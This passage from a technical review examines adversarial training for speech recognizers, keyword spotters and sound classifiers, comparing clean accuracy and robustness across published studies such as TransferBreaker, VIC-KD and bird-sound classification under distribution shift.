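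The Mandarin result in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* probably arose because Liao and colleagues trained the defended models on the AISHELL-1 training set but fine-tuned the baseline on its smaller development set. Their four versions of adversarial training had character error rates between 5.2% and 5.9%, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same training set might have produced even lower rates. In English, the baseline was the original Whisper-small, so the rise of about one point in error rate combines the effect of adversarial training with any effect of fine-tuning on audiobooks.

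In the experiments by Kürzinger and colleagues, the adversarially trained models were smaller, and only about one batch in forty included attacked speech. The gain was nearly the same in all recording conditions, at 2.1 points on the ordinary test talks, 2.6 with faint white noise (30 decibels) and 2.5 with loud white noise (5 decibels). A recognizer that had learned to ignore perturbations should have gained more as the noise increased, so it seems more likely that the training improved the model generally.

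Joshi and colleagues measured the smallest increase in WER, but on only 100 utterances. Random smoothing alone raised WER from 4.53% to 4.66%, and adding adversarial fine-tuning raised it to 4.73%, a difference of one or two words. Their more robust systems had higher WERs. Fine-tuning a denoiser and the recognizer together gave 5.2%, and updating only the denoiser, which was most robust to the 500-step attack at ε = 0.01, gave 5.6%.

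#### More wrong words but fewer wrong letters

The mixPGD experiments have a matched baseline, but WER and character error rate moved in opposite directions.

| Training | Clean WER | Clean character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.8% | 11.3% |
| FGSM | 33.7% | 10.9% |
| PGD | 33.2% | 10.6% |
| Feature scattering | 30.0% | 9.7% |
| mixPGD | 29.0% | 9.3% |

Every kind of adversarial training tested by Huq and colleagues lowered the character error rate on clean speech. After PGD training, however, the recognizer spread its mistakes over more words, which raised its word error rate (WER). One wrong letter makes the whole word count as wrong, so many slight misspellings raise WER more than a few badly garbled words do. With a language model to repair slight misspellings, the PGD-trained recognizer might have lost much less word accuracy, or even gained some.

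### Why resisting attacks can cost accuracy

For a small ε, adversarial training acts roughly as a penalty on the model's sensitivity to its input, so the model reacts less to small details. This reduces errors on new speech when those details are accidents of the training recordings, but causes errors when they help to tell words apart. Clean WER can rise or fall, depending on which effect is larger.

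A standard example from image research shows why the second effect can persist no matter how much data there is. Suppose a sound could be one of two phonemes. One strong cue is right 95% of the time and is too large for an attacker to change. There are also 100 independent weak cues, each with a mean of 0.25 in favor of the right answer and a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so it is right 99.4% of the time. An attacker who can shift every weak cue by 0.5 changes the mean to −0.25, and the average is then right only 0.6% of the time.

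A model that relies on the weak cues is more accurate on clean speech but useless under attack. A robust model has to rely on the strong cue, which limits it to 95% accuracy. The faint high-frequency hiss that separates "f" from "th" could be one such weak cue, since a small perturbation can mask it.

People can still understand attacked speech when the perturbations are barely noticeable. The perturbed recordings that Nafez and colleagues used for testing scored 0.97 out of 1 on an automatic measure of intelligibility. This suggests that enough reliable cues survive to recognize the words, so the loss of accuracy at this level is more likely due to the limits of current models and training methods than inevitable.

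Results from the same study give the clearest view of the trade-off. The table averages Whisper-medium and wav2vec 2.0 XLSR over Polish and Portuguese.

| Fine-tuning | Clean WER | WER under white-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.5% | Probably above 90% |
| Examples built on the public model | 16.1% | 66% |
| TransferBreaker | 17.0% | 58% |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 18.2% | 58% |

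The figure for ordinary fine-tuning is an estimate, because perturbations built on the public models already raised WER to 92%. Every method that improved robustness also reduced accuracy, some more than others. TransferBreaker was as robust to white-box attacks as standard adversarial fine-tuning, and its WER on clean speech was 1.2 points lower.

Longer training recovered little of the lost accuracy on clean speech. Doubling the epochs of standard adversarial fine-tuning on Polish lowered clean WER from 12.9% to 12.5% for Whisper and from 17.3% to 17.0% for wav2vec 2.0. Ordinary fine-tuning had reached 9.6% and 12.2% with half as many epochs.

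Cleaning the audio before transcription can raise WER on clean speech even more. A diffusion model that regenerates each recording raised Whisper's WER on clean Polish speech from 9.6% to 23.1%. A speech denoiser raised it only to 10.9% but gave much weaker protection.

### Background noise and phone audio

Nafez and colleagues also tested the Polish models on two kinds of ordinary distortion. One was babble from many people talking, 15 decibels quieter than the speech. The other was compression with AMR-NB, a format for mobile phone calls, at 6.7 kilobits per second.

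| Recognizer | Fine-tuning | Clean | Babble | Phone compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | Ordinary | 9.6% | 12.9% | 17.8% |
| Whisper-medium | TransferBreaker | 12.0% | 13.2% | 15.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 XLSR | Ordinary | 12.2% | 22.6% | 29.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 XLSR | TransferBreaker | 16.8% | 20.7% | 25.1% |
| MMS | Ordinary | 8.9% | 15.6% | 20.1% |
| MMS | TransferBreaker | 10.7% | 14.1% | 17.2% |

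TransferBreaker lowered WER on compressed speech for all three recognizers, and on babble for two. Whether this outweighs the higher WER on clean speech depends on the audio a service receives. In a mixture of clean recordings and compressed phone calls, the two effects would cancel out if calls made up slightly more than half of the speech for Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, or nearly 40% for MMS.

The study doesn't include a model fine-tuned on speech with ordinary noise and phone compression added, which is the obvious alternative for a developer who isn't worried about attackers. It also reports no noise results for standard adversarial fine-tuning, so the gains may come from TransferBreaker's penalty on changes in the encoder's output or from adversarial examples of any kind.

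### Separating the explanations

The choice of baseline clearly affects the results, because Nafez and colleagues' results change direction when the baseline changes. The other explanations are harder to separate using the published experiments.

When everything else stays the same, the amount of attacked speech in training affects accuracy. In TransferBreaker's loss, increasing the weight on attacked speech from 2 to 4 and then to 6 raised clean WER on Polish from 11.5% to 12.0% and 13.2% for Whisper, and from 16.1% to 16.8% and 17.4% for wav2vec 2.0. Going from 4 to 6 did not improve robustness to base-model attacks. But the proportion of attacked speech does not alone determine whether accuracy rises or falls. Qi and colleagues' algorithm updates the model only on perturbed speech, and the model's error rate on audiobooks stayed flat.

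The best evidence on the perturbation budget (ε) again comes from experiments that varied nothing else. In Qi and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar speech, average WER was 36.5% with no perturbation, 34.4% at ε = 0.005, 32.6% at 0.01 and 33.2% at 0.015. Sun and colleagues found consistent gains on CHiME-4 only for ε below about 0.25. Both results are consistent with the penalty helping only in moderation.

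Across studies, though, ε is a poor predictor of how much WER rises. Huq and colleagues used an ε of only 0.00004, and PGD training raised WER by more than four points, while Joshi and colleagues used values up to 0.02 with almost no increase. Joshi and colleagues started from a model already trained on 960 hours of speech, whereas Huq and colleagues used much less speech, so the starting point may matter more than ε.

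Perturbations of the same size can also differ in how hard they are for the model. Nafez and colleagues measured a clean WER, averaged over three recognizers and three languages, of 16.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, 18.9% after training on examples built on the frozen public model, and 21.2% after standard adversarial fine-tuning. Both adversarial methods used the same perturbation limit of 22 decibels. The frozen model's examples are easier for the model being trained, and training on them raised clean WER by about half as much.

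Adversarial training doesn't always improve a weak baseline, even though a weak baseline has more room for improvement. The mixPGD experiments used the weakest recognizer in the matched comparisons, and its WER rose, while Kim and colleagues improved models that already had error rates near 2%.

The match between training and test speech explains more of the pattern. In Sun and colleagues' study, accuracy fell on clean speech and improved most under noise combined with channel distortion. Qi and colleagues found no gains on audiobooks but large gains on other kinds of speech. TransferBreaker raised WER on clean recordings and lowered it on compressed ones. In all three studies, perturbed training helped most where the test speech was difficult or unlike the training data. The main exception is Kim and colleagues, who trained and tested on audiobooks and still made small gains.

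Regularization should help most when training data is scarce, because a model is then more likely to learn accidental details. Of the four recognizers that Kim and colleagues trained on both 100 and 960 hours of speech, three gained more with 100 hours, while wav2vec 2.0 Large gained more with 960. In 2019, Sun and colleagues had found a smaller benefit on a larger Mandarin corpus.

At the perturbation budgets that defenses use, adversarial training raised clean WER even when training data was scarce. TransferBreaker raised Whisper's clean WER from 15.8% to 17.6% with about two and a half hours of Finnish, and from 20.7% to 22.1% with slightly less Vietnamese. The small Kaldi recognizer trained on five hours of speech nearly doubled its clean WER at ε = 0.002. None of these studies varied the amount of data and the budget together. Training one recognizer on 10, 100 and 1,000 hours at several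 values of ε, each with an ordinarily trained control, would show at what budget the loss of useful cues begins to outweigh the benefit of regularization.

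## Adversarial training of keyword spotters

A keyword spotter assigns one of a few labels to about a second of audio. FGSM and PGD therefore work on it much as they do on an image classifier, without the alignments and decoders that complicate transcription. The main constraint is size, because the model has to run all day on a phone, speaker or earphones without draining the battery. *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (López-Espejo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compares systems with between 12,000 and 5.3 million parameters, while wav2vec 2.0 Base has 94 million. The review *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (2025) still focuses mainly on reducing size and computation.

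The model slides a window along the incoming audio and, at each position, estimates the probability of each keyword and of anything else. The device responds when a keyword's probability passes a threshold. A false alarm occurs when the device responds but nobody has said the keyword, and a miss occurs when it doesn't respond to a spoken keyword. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses, so researchers often fix the false alarm rate at a value such as one per hour and compare miss rates.

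López-Espejo and colleagues consider false alarms worse than missed keywords in most products, since a voice assistant that activates by mistake streams private speech to a server. They also show that accuracy can be misleading, because a system that never responds is right 80% of the time if two words in ten are keywords.

Most published tests nevertheless report accuracy on Google's Speech Commands. The second version of this dataset has 105,829 clips, each containing one of 35 words and lasting a second or less. The words are about equally common, and a model labels each clip separately.

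### Retraining on FGSM examples and smoothing the output

Two studies from 2019 used adversarial examples to improve wake-word detection in ordinary use. *Adversarial Examples for Improving End-to-end Attention-based Small-footprint Keyword Spotting* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) argued that a good detector's misses and false alarms are already a kind of adversarial example, because they differ only slightly from inputs it handles correctly. The detector in this study used attention, which *Attention-based End-to-End Models for Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (2018) had tested in two forms, one that averages the encoded frames into a single vector and one that learns how much weight to give each frame.

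FGSM examples badly degraded the trained detector's performance. Retraining it with these examples added to the training data cut misses by 45.6% at one false alarm per hour. The researchers appear to have generated the examples only once, against the trained detector, whereas min-max training regenerates them as the weights change.

The 45.6% is for ordinary recordings from a smart speaker, so it does not measure resistance to FGSM. The test set lasted seven hours, according to López-Espejo and colleagues, so at most seven false alarms determined the threshold. One or two more by chance could have changed the miss rate noticeably.

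Wang, Sun and Xie (2019) used a smaller kind of convolutional network, built from depthwise separable layers, in *Virtual Adversarial Training for DS-CNN Based Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting*. An ordinary layer with 3×3 filters, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has 9 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights. A depthwise separable layer with the same dimensions filters each channel separately and then mixes the channels, which takes 9 × 64 + 64 × 64 = 4,672 weights.

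They added the label-free smoothing penalty of Miyato and colleagues to the loss instead of adding attacked clips to the data. On speech recorded at a distance with a circular microphone array, the penalty cut misses by 31.9% relative to ordinary training and by 10.3% relative to training on adversarial examples. Training on adversarial examples thus cut misses by about 24% relative to ordinary training, about half the reduction in the earlier study, though the network and the recordings were both different. These figures, too, are for distant speech and not for attacks.

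An earlier study did attack its defended model. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Training of Neural Networks by Regularizing Adversarial Gradients*, trained without adversarial examples and penalized the gradient directly:

loss = cross-entropy + c · ‖ ∇ₓ [ (highest wrong score) − (correct score) ] ‖

If this gradient is small, a small change in the input can't easily make the model rank a wrong label above the correct one. The penalty requires one extra backward pass per training step. On Speech Commands, the defended model's accuracy ranged from 16% to 55% under FGSM and from 9% to 48% under an iterative attack based on Carlini and Wagner's, depending on the size of the perturbation.

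### Separate statistics for clean and attacked clips

A research team at Meta suspected that mixing clean and attacked clips harms a small model through its batch normalization layers. During training, these layers rescale each channel's activations using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the current batch:

a′ = (a − μ) / σ

A learned scale and shift follow. In use, the layer applies averages of μ and σ that it stored during training.

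Suppose a channel has mean 0 on clean clips and mean 2 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. An equal mixture of the two has mean 1 and standard deviation 1.41, which fits neither kind of clip. Normalizing with these stored statistics turns a typical clean activation of 0 into −0.71, whereas statistics from clean clips alone would leave it at 0.

In *Disentangled Training with Adversarial Examples For Robust Small-footprint Keyword Spotting*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) give attacked clips their own normalization layers, a remedy borrowed from image research. Clean and attacked clips still train the same convolution weights. After training, developers keep only the normalization layers for clean clips, so the device runs a model of the original size, here about 250,000 parameters.

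The full version also separates the training data by source. Clean speech, speech with added noise and speech masked by SpecAugment each get their own normalization layers, and so does the attacked version of each. The attacks used eight PGD steps.

The team trained the model on recordings of American speakers saying four phrases, such as "volume up", and tested it on five other English accents with background noise. The table shows the keywords missed when the model falsely accepts 1% of the clips without a keyword.

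| Training | Misses, noise at 20 dB | Misses, noise at 10 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech only | 9.0% | 13.6% |
| Noise and SpecAugment | 6.3% | 12.0% |
| The same, with attacked clips | 6.2% | 10.0% |
| Separate statistics for attacked clips | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Separate statistics for several attack strengths | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| Separate statistics for every data source | 5.0% | 7.2% |

With shared statistics, training on attacked clips made almost no difference in mild noise and removed about a sixth of the misses in louder noise. Separating the statistics helped more. In the louder noise, the best model had 40% fewer misses than the one trained with ordinary augmentation, but adversarial examples may not account for all of this gain. The study didn't test a model that kept separate statistics for each data source without using attacked clips, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes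 from the separation alone.

A 1% false acceptance rate is also too high for a wake word. If each clip lasts about a second, that is about 36 false alarms per hour of continuous speech.

On the first version of Speech Commands, accuracy rose from 97.32% with ordinary augmentation to 97.64% with attacked clips and 97.81% with the full method. The test set has roughly 6,500 clips, so the last gain amounts to about 11 more clips classified correctly.

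Wang, Wan and colleagues did not test the model under attack, and its design may be poorly suited to resisting attacks. An attacked clip would pass through the normalization layers for clean speech, which never happens in training. The shared weights learned to handle attacked clips only after different normalization layers had rescaled them.

### VIC-KD

Knowledge distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. *VIC-KD* (Guimarães, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) used it to build keyword spotters that resist white-box attacks. The teachers were wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, fine-tuned on Speech Commands. The students were two convolutional designs, XVector (80,400 parameters) and TC-ResNet (67,700 parameters). Each student needs at most 1/2,000 of the teacher's computation per clip.

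Each training step starts with two versions of one clip, made by randomly adding noise or echo, changing the speed, or deleting short pieces. The teacher encodes the first version as a vector Z, a weighted mixture of its layers averaged over time. A ten-step PGD-like attack perturbs the second version, and the student encodes the result. One output layer of the student predicts the word, and another produces a vector Z′ of the same length as Z. The loss on these vectors has three parts with equal weight:

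L_VICReg = Var(Z′) + Inv(Z, Z′) + Cov(Z′)

The invariance term is the mean squared difference between Z and Z′, so it pulls the student's representation of an attacked clip toward the teacher's representation of a clean one. The variance term keeps the student from giving every clip in a batch the same vector. The covariance term discourages different parts of the vector from carrying the same information, which would waste the limited capacity of such a small model.

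The complete loss is a weighted average of L_VICReg and the loss from TRADES, an adversarial training method for images. TRADES trains on the correct label for the clean input and penalizes any difference between the model's outputs on the clean and attacked inputs.

Two earlier methods also combine distillation with attacks. Adversarially robust distillation (ARD) matches the student's output probabilities to the teacher's while training on attacked inputs. Robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD) also replaces the correct labels with the teacher's probabilities.

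The tests used AutoAttack, here a set of three gradient-based attacks, with ε = 0.0015 on the waveform. This corresponds to an SNR of about 30 decibels for speech of typical loudness. The table gives accuracy on 12 classes. The teacher in the last four rows is an ordinarily trained wav2vec 2.0.

| Training | XVector, clean | XVector, attacked | TC-ResNet, clean | TC-ResNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
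| Ordinary | 96.4% | 3.1% | 95.0% | 2.7% |
| TRADES, no teacher | 94.7% | 80.3% | 93.7% | 79.3% |
| Plain distillation | 96.8% | 7.6% | 95.8% | 5.5% |
| ARD | 95.4% | 79.7% | 94.5% | 76.4% |
| RSLAD | 95.4% | 80.8% | 94.7% | 78.1% |
| VIC-KD | 96.5% | 86.1% | 95.3% | 83.8% |

VIC-KD was the most robust method for both students, and its clean accuracy was within half a percentage point of plain distillation. TRADES alone lowered clean accuracy by more than a point. The results were similar with WavLM as the teacher. The abstract reports gains of 12% over ARD and 8% over RSLAD. These are relative gains and match one pairing, WavLM with TC-ResNet, where the differences were 9 and 6 percentage points.

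Guimarães and colleagues also tried teachers made robust with TRADES, but the students did not inherit this robustness. With plain distillation, the students' accuracy under attack was 4% to 7%, below the 8% expected from random guessing. VIC-KD students averaged 84.8% under attack with ordinary teachers and 84.7% with robust ones. The robustness evidently comes from attacking the student during training, while the teacher provides a good representation of each word for the student to retain. A developer can therefore skip the extra training needed to make the teacher robust.

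Part of VIC-KD's lead comes from its training conditions. It was trained for 250 epochs, compared with 100 for the TRADES models, and it used the altered copies of each clip, which the ARD and RSLAD models in the table apparently did not. When Guimarães and colleagues gave ARD and RSLAD the same copies, both overtook TRADES on TC-ResNet, which neither had done without them. VIC-KD still performed best, and it beat TRADES even without the copies, so its loss function does seem to help. VIC-KD takes four times as long to train as RSLAD.

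### Spoken Arabic letters

The Arabic study, *Towards stable AI systems for Evaluating Arabic Pronunciations*, covers a task close to keyword spotting but defends only part of the system. Its dataset has about 10,000 recordings of single letters, each with one of four vowel marks, for a total of 112 classes. A frozen multilingual wav2vec 2.0 model turns each recording into a single vector of 1,024 values, which a small three-layer network then classifies.

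PGD perturbs that vector, not the audio. With ε = 0.05, it cut the ordinary classifier's accuracy from about 65% to 32%. After PGD training, the drop was 9%. The results also show clean accuracy on the test set falling from 66% to 59%, although the abstract describes it as preserved. If the 9% drop is in percentage points from 59%, the trained classifier was right about half the time under attack.

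These numbers don't show what would happen if someone altered the recording. The wav2vec encoder is undefended, and an attack like the one by Wu and colleagues could push the vector far outside the range the classifier trained on. According to the study, PGD training should also help with changes in speed, pitch and background noise, but the study reports accuracy only under PGD.

### Does model size limit robustness?

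A model's size alone does not protect it from adversarial attacks. After ordinary training, wav2vec 2.0, which has 94 million parameters, classified only 9.4% of clips correctly under the attack used in the VIC-KD tests, close to the accuracy of random guessing.

After TRADES training, the large models wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM had 93.8% and 94.8% accuracy under attack, 3 to 4 points below their clean accuracy. The gap was over 14 points for the two small models. A robust model has to give the same answer for every input within ε of each clip, which may require a more complicated decision boundary than a small network can represent.

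However, the large models had also learned from huge amounts of unlabeled speech. The comparison includes no large model trained from scratch, so it can't separate the effect of size from that of pretraining. VIC-KD narrowed XVector's gap from 14 points to 10 without adding parameters to the deployed model, so TRADES had not reached the limit of what the small network could do. But XVector was still nearly 8 points less accurate under attack than a wav2vec 2.0 model trained with TRADES.

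Small devices also store weights with fewer bits, a step called quantization, which can change a model's robustness after training. The survey *TinyML Security* (2024) cites tests in which 8-bit networks resisted four attacks better than 16-bit and full-precision versions. All four attacks query the model without reading its gradients. But *David and Goliath* (2024), an experimental study of quantized networks for microcontrollers, describes earlier findings as scattered and sometimes contradictory, partly because large processors and microcontrollers quantize differently.

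Rounding can also make an attack look weaker than it is, because the gradients of the full-precision model don't quite match those of the quantized model on the device. Developers should therefore attack the quantized model itself. *TinyML Security* still describes training-based defenses as the most realistic choice for tiny devices, since cleaning up the input often takes more computation than these devices can spare.

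### From one-second clips to continuous listening

A detector that moves its window every tenth of a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. To raise at most one false alarm per hour, it can wrongly detect a keyword in only one window in 36,000. The standard Speech Commands test set has about 6,700 clips without a keyword, which is too few to measure such a low rate, even without an attack.

Robust accuracy also counts every wrong label equally, although causing a miss and a false alarm are different tasks for an attacker. If the keyword lasts 0.6 seconds and the window 0.9 seconds, about four successive windows contain the whole word. To cause a miss, an attacker has to make the model misclassify all of them with the same altered audio. For a false alarm, one window scoring above the threshold may be enough, unless the device averages its decisions over time.

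López-Espejo and colleagues describe assistants in which a tiny detector runs all the time, a larger one on the same device checks its alarms, and a server checks them again. The later checks can reject a false alarm, but they can't recover a keyword that the first detector misses, because they never receive the audio. The smallest model is therefore the only defense against an attacker who wants to stop the assistant from responding.

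Li, Qu and colleagues (2019) attempted that kind of attack in *Adversarial Music*, designing inconspicuous background music to stop an Alexa-like detector from responding to its wake word. The attacker doesn't know what people will say while the music plays, so the music can't be tailored to each recording as AutoAttack's perturbations are. It has to work over any speech, which makes it a universal perturbation.

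In *Cortical Features for Defense Against Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Kavalerov, Zheng and colleagues (2021) came closer to testing these conditions. Their detector, modeled on one published by Amazon researchers, labels every moment of the audio as wake word, other speech or no speech. They attacked it with universal noise and with adversarial music. Their defense, a set of features that imitate the auditory cortex, weakened both kinds of attack without adversarial training. On unattacked audio, the detector missed 5% of wake words with or without the defense at one false alarm per hour. At one false alarm per ten hours, it missed 10% with the defense and 7% without it, but this comparison is shaky because a three-hour test set would contain less than one false alarm at that rate.

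The universal noise was audible even at 25 decibels, so an attacker who can't adapt to each clip seems to need a louder sound. A model trained with PGD on single clips might resist such noise, because finding one perturbation that works for all speech is harder than finding one for each clip. But it might also fail, since the noise can exceed the ε used in training. Researchers could settle this by playing universal noise over several hundred hours of ordinary household audio to a VIC-KD student and an undefended student, and counting misses and false alarms separately.

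## Adversarial training of sound classifiers

Most classifiers of city noise, music and animal calls use neural networks designed for images. A program first converts the recording into a spectrogram, a table of the sound's energy at each time and frequency, and the network classifies it as it would an image. Researchers can therefore reuse attacks and defenses developed for images almost unchanged. But an attacker has to alter the sound itself, and changing a spectrogram's values individually may produce one that doesn't correspond to any sound.

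### Spectrograms that match no recording

*Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers* (Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal, 2020) computed spectrograms from windows of 2,048 samples, taken every 512 samples. Each window gives 1,025 energies, so the resulting table holds about twice as many numbers as the recording. Only a tiny fraction of possible tables can therefore come from audio, and changing every entry by +ε or −ε almost certainly produces a table that no recording could give.

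In *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015) corrected the spectrogram after every gradient step of the attack so that it remained one that real audio could produce. They combined the altered magnitudes with the phase of the original recording (the timing of each frequency's wave), converted the result to audio, and computed a new spectrogram from that audio for the next step.

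Without such a correction, a test can underestimate a model's robustness, because some of the perturbations that fool it could never be played as sound. It can also overestimate robustness, because faint noise in a quiet passage can change log energies by far more than ε. So robustness on spectrograms may not carry over to audio. Neither Alfonso Sallo and colleagues nor the bird-sound researchers discussed below tested their defended models on attacked audio.

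Undefended sound classifiers are vulnerable to altered audio. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) attacked networks that take audio samples directly. Its universal perturbations caused a wrong label more than 83% of the time, or a label chosen by the attacker more than 85% of the time.

### Early results on music and environmental sounds

Kereliuk and colleagues trained two genre classifiers on the Latin Music Database, which has 3,229 tracks in ten genres. One network classified each 46-millisecond frame separately, and the other, a convolutional network, classified 2.35-second blocks. For adversarial training, they moved each spectrogram one gradient step toward a randomly chosen genre and kept the correct label. Their full attack took up to 100 steps, corrected the spectrogram after each one, and put practically no limit on the size of the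 change. It was too slow to repeat throughout training, so they used it only for testing.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single frames | Ordinary | 63% | 3% | 37.8 dB |
| Single frames | Adversarial | 55% | 6% | 36.5 dB |
| 2.35-second blocks | Ordinary | 63% | 21% | 9.6 dB |
| 2.35-second blocks | Adversarial | 56% | 21% | 9.7 dB |

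An attack without a size limit should eventually fool almost any classifier, so the SNR is the better measure of robustness. Adversarial training changed it by at most about one decibel, and clean accuracy fell by seven or eight points. Kereliuk and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples are so numerous in high-dimensional space that training on a few does not help with the rest. A mismatch between training and testing could also explain the failure, since the models were trained on single uncorrected steps and tested against up to 100 corrected ones. Speaker recognizers trained with FGSM later failed against PGD in a similar way.

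Alfonso Sallo and colleagues got somewhat better results on environmental sounds. They used ESC-50, which has 2,000 five-second clips in 50 classes, and UrbanSound8K, which has 8,732 clips in ten classes such as sirens and drilling. They fine-tuned six image networks on Fourier spectrograms and on wavelet spectrograms, which are made with short waves of different lengths instead of windows of a fixed length. They also tried adding tonnetz features, which describe harmony.

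The defended models were trained on FGSM examples and then tested against six attacks, five of them white-box. The table shows averages across the six networks. The last column shows how much larger a perturbation had to be against a defended model than against the undefended one to reach a success score above 90%.

| Dataset and input | Clean accuracy before | Drop after adversarial training | Perturbation needed |
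|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50, Fourier | 67.5% | 10.3 | 1.9 times |
| ESC-50, wavelet | 68.9% | 13.6 | 1.8 times |
| ESC-50, Fourier and tonnetz | 68.2% | 23.3 | 1.9 times |
| ESC-50, wavelet and tonnetz | 68.8% | 20.1 | 2.1 times |
| UrbanSound8K, Fourier | 88.0% | 15.6 | 1.8 times |
| UrbanSound8K, wavelet | 89.1% | 17.0 | 2.3 times |
| UrbanSound8K, Fourier and tonnetz | 88.4% | 22.3 | 2.0 times |
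| UrbanSound8K, wavelet and tonnetz | 89.4% | 24.1 | 2.0 times |

Alfonso Sallo and colleagues do not make clear whether the drops in accuracy are percentage points or percentages of the original value. Either way, the models lost a lot of accuracy, and an attacker needed only about twice the perturbation to fool them. Tonnetz features made the accuracy loss much worse on ESC-50 and added little to clean accuracy or robustness. The attacks' success score exceeded 90% on every model when the perturbation's total size was unlimited, but fell to between 49% and 59% on the defended models when the researchers limited it.

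Even without adversarial training, the choice of spectrogram affects a classifier's robustness. In *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models*, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2022) found that more accurate classifiers were generally less robust to six attacks. Classifiers trained on wavelet spectrograms were a partial exception, since they had high accuracy and took relatively more effort to attack.

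### Bird calls recorded in new places

In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) were mainly interested in accuracy on ordinary recordings. They used the BirdSet benchmark, training models on recordings made by pointing a microphone at one bird and testing them on continuous recordings from fixed field sensors, where several species may call at once over wind and other noise. Each of the seven test sets covers 21 to 132 species.

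The two networks tested, ConvNeXt and AudioProtoPNet, have about 88 million parameters each. ConvNeXt is a convolutional image network. AudioProtoPNet uses the same network but compares its output with prototypes, which are learned examples of each species' call, so that a person can see which prototypes led to a decision. The input was a log-mel spectrogram of a five-second clip.

#### Attacking the output or the embedding

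The training method combines TRADES with small changes to the model's weights:

minimize over θ, maximize over v: L( f(x; θ+v), y ) + L( f(x+δ; θ+v), f(x; θ+v) )

The two terms come from TRADES. The first is the clean loss and the second is the consistency penalty. The weight change v, limited to 0.5% of each layer's size, makes both terms as large as possible. The model therefore has to work even when its weights are slightly changed, which tends to help robustness carry over to new data.

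A single FGSM step produces δ in one of two ways. An output attack raises the loss on the correct labels. An embedding attack ignores the labels and changes the network's internal representation z, a grid of 8 × 19 vectors. It maximizes the average over grid positions i of

1 − max( 0, cos( zᵢ(x+δ), zᵢ(x) ) )

As in feature scattering, the embedding attack's gradient is zero at the clean clip. Heinrich and colleagues get a nonzero gradient by adding small random changes to the weights while computing δ. But the direction of the FGSM step then depends partly on those changes, which may make the attack weaker for adversarial training.

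They tried values of ε from 0.001 to 0.2 on a separate set of field recordings from Pennsylvania and chose 0.1. These values apply to log energies divided by a standard deviation of 13.2. If the energies are in decibels, which seems likely given that number, ε = 0.1 lets an attack change each frequency band by 1.3 decibels, or about 35% of its energy.

#### Accuracy on clean field recordings

The scores in the next table are class mean average precision (cmAP), which measures how well the model ranks clips containing a given species above other clips, averaged over species. A perfect score is 1. Each cell shows the scores for ordinary training, training on embedding attacks, and training on output attacks, in that order. The second column is an estimate, from a separate bird-sound model, of how much the test recordings differ from the training recordings.

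| Place | Estimated difference | ConvNeXt | AudioProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon basin | 10,925 | 0.25, 0.29, 0.31 | 0.25, 0.30, 0.32 |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | 9,368 | 0.34, 0.37, 0.39 | 0.36, 0.38, 0.40 |
| Europe | 8,724 | 0.68, 0.68, 0.69 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.68 |
| Sierra Nevada | 7,974 | 0.31, 0.32, 0.34 | 0.30, 0.32, 0.35 |
| Northeastern United States | 7,945 | 0.37, 0.41, 0.44 | 0.37, 0.41, 0.44 |
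| Hawaii | 7,692 | 0.24, 0.23, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26, 0.25 |
| High Sierra Nevada | 7,621 | 0.46, 0.43, 0.47 | 0.46, 0.48, 0.50 |
| Average | – | 0.38, 0.39, 0.41 | 0.38, 0.41, 0.42 |

Training on output attacks gave the higher average for both networks, with relative gains of 8% for ConvNeXt and 10.5% for AudioProtoPNet. There was almost no gain for Hawaii and Europe. Heinrich and colleagues trained each version five times but tested only the run with the lowest validation loss, so it is unknown how much the results vary by chance.

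#### Robustness to PGD

The white-box tests used ten PGD steps from one random start. Heinrich and colleagues report a score equal to exp(1 − clean cmAP / attacked cmAP). The score is 1 for a model that keeps its full cmAP under attack, 0.37 for one that keeps half, and 0.14 for one that keeps a third. The table averages these scores over the seven test sets.

| Network and training | Output attack, ε = 0.001 | Output, 0.01 | Output, 0.05 to 0.2 | Embedding attack, ε = 0.01 | Embedding, 0.05 | Embedding, 0.1 | Embedding, 0.2 |
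|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ordinary | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ConvNeXt, embedding attacks | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| ConvNeXt, output attacks | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| AudioProtoPNet, ordinary | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AudioProtoPNet, embedding attacks | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
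| AudioProtoPNet, output attacks | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Embedding attacks at ε = 0.001 had almost no effect on any model. Training on output attacks gave the best protection, even against embedding attacks. But the defense nearly failed against output attacks, which matter most for wrong labels. The best model was trained at ε = 0.1, but an output attack at ε = 0.01 reduced its cmAP to about a third of its clean value. At ε = 0.1, every model's score rounded to zero. Much of this weakness probably comes from training on single-step FGSM attacks.

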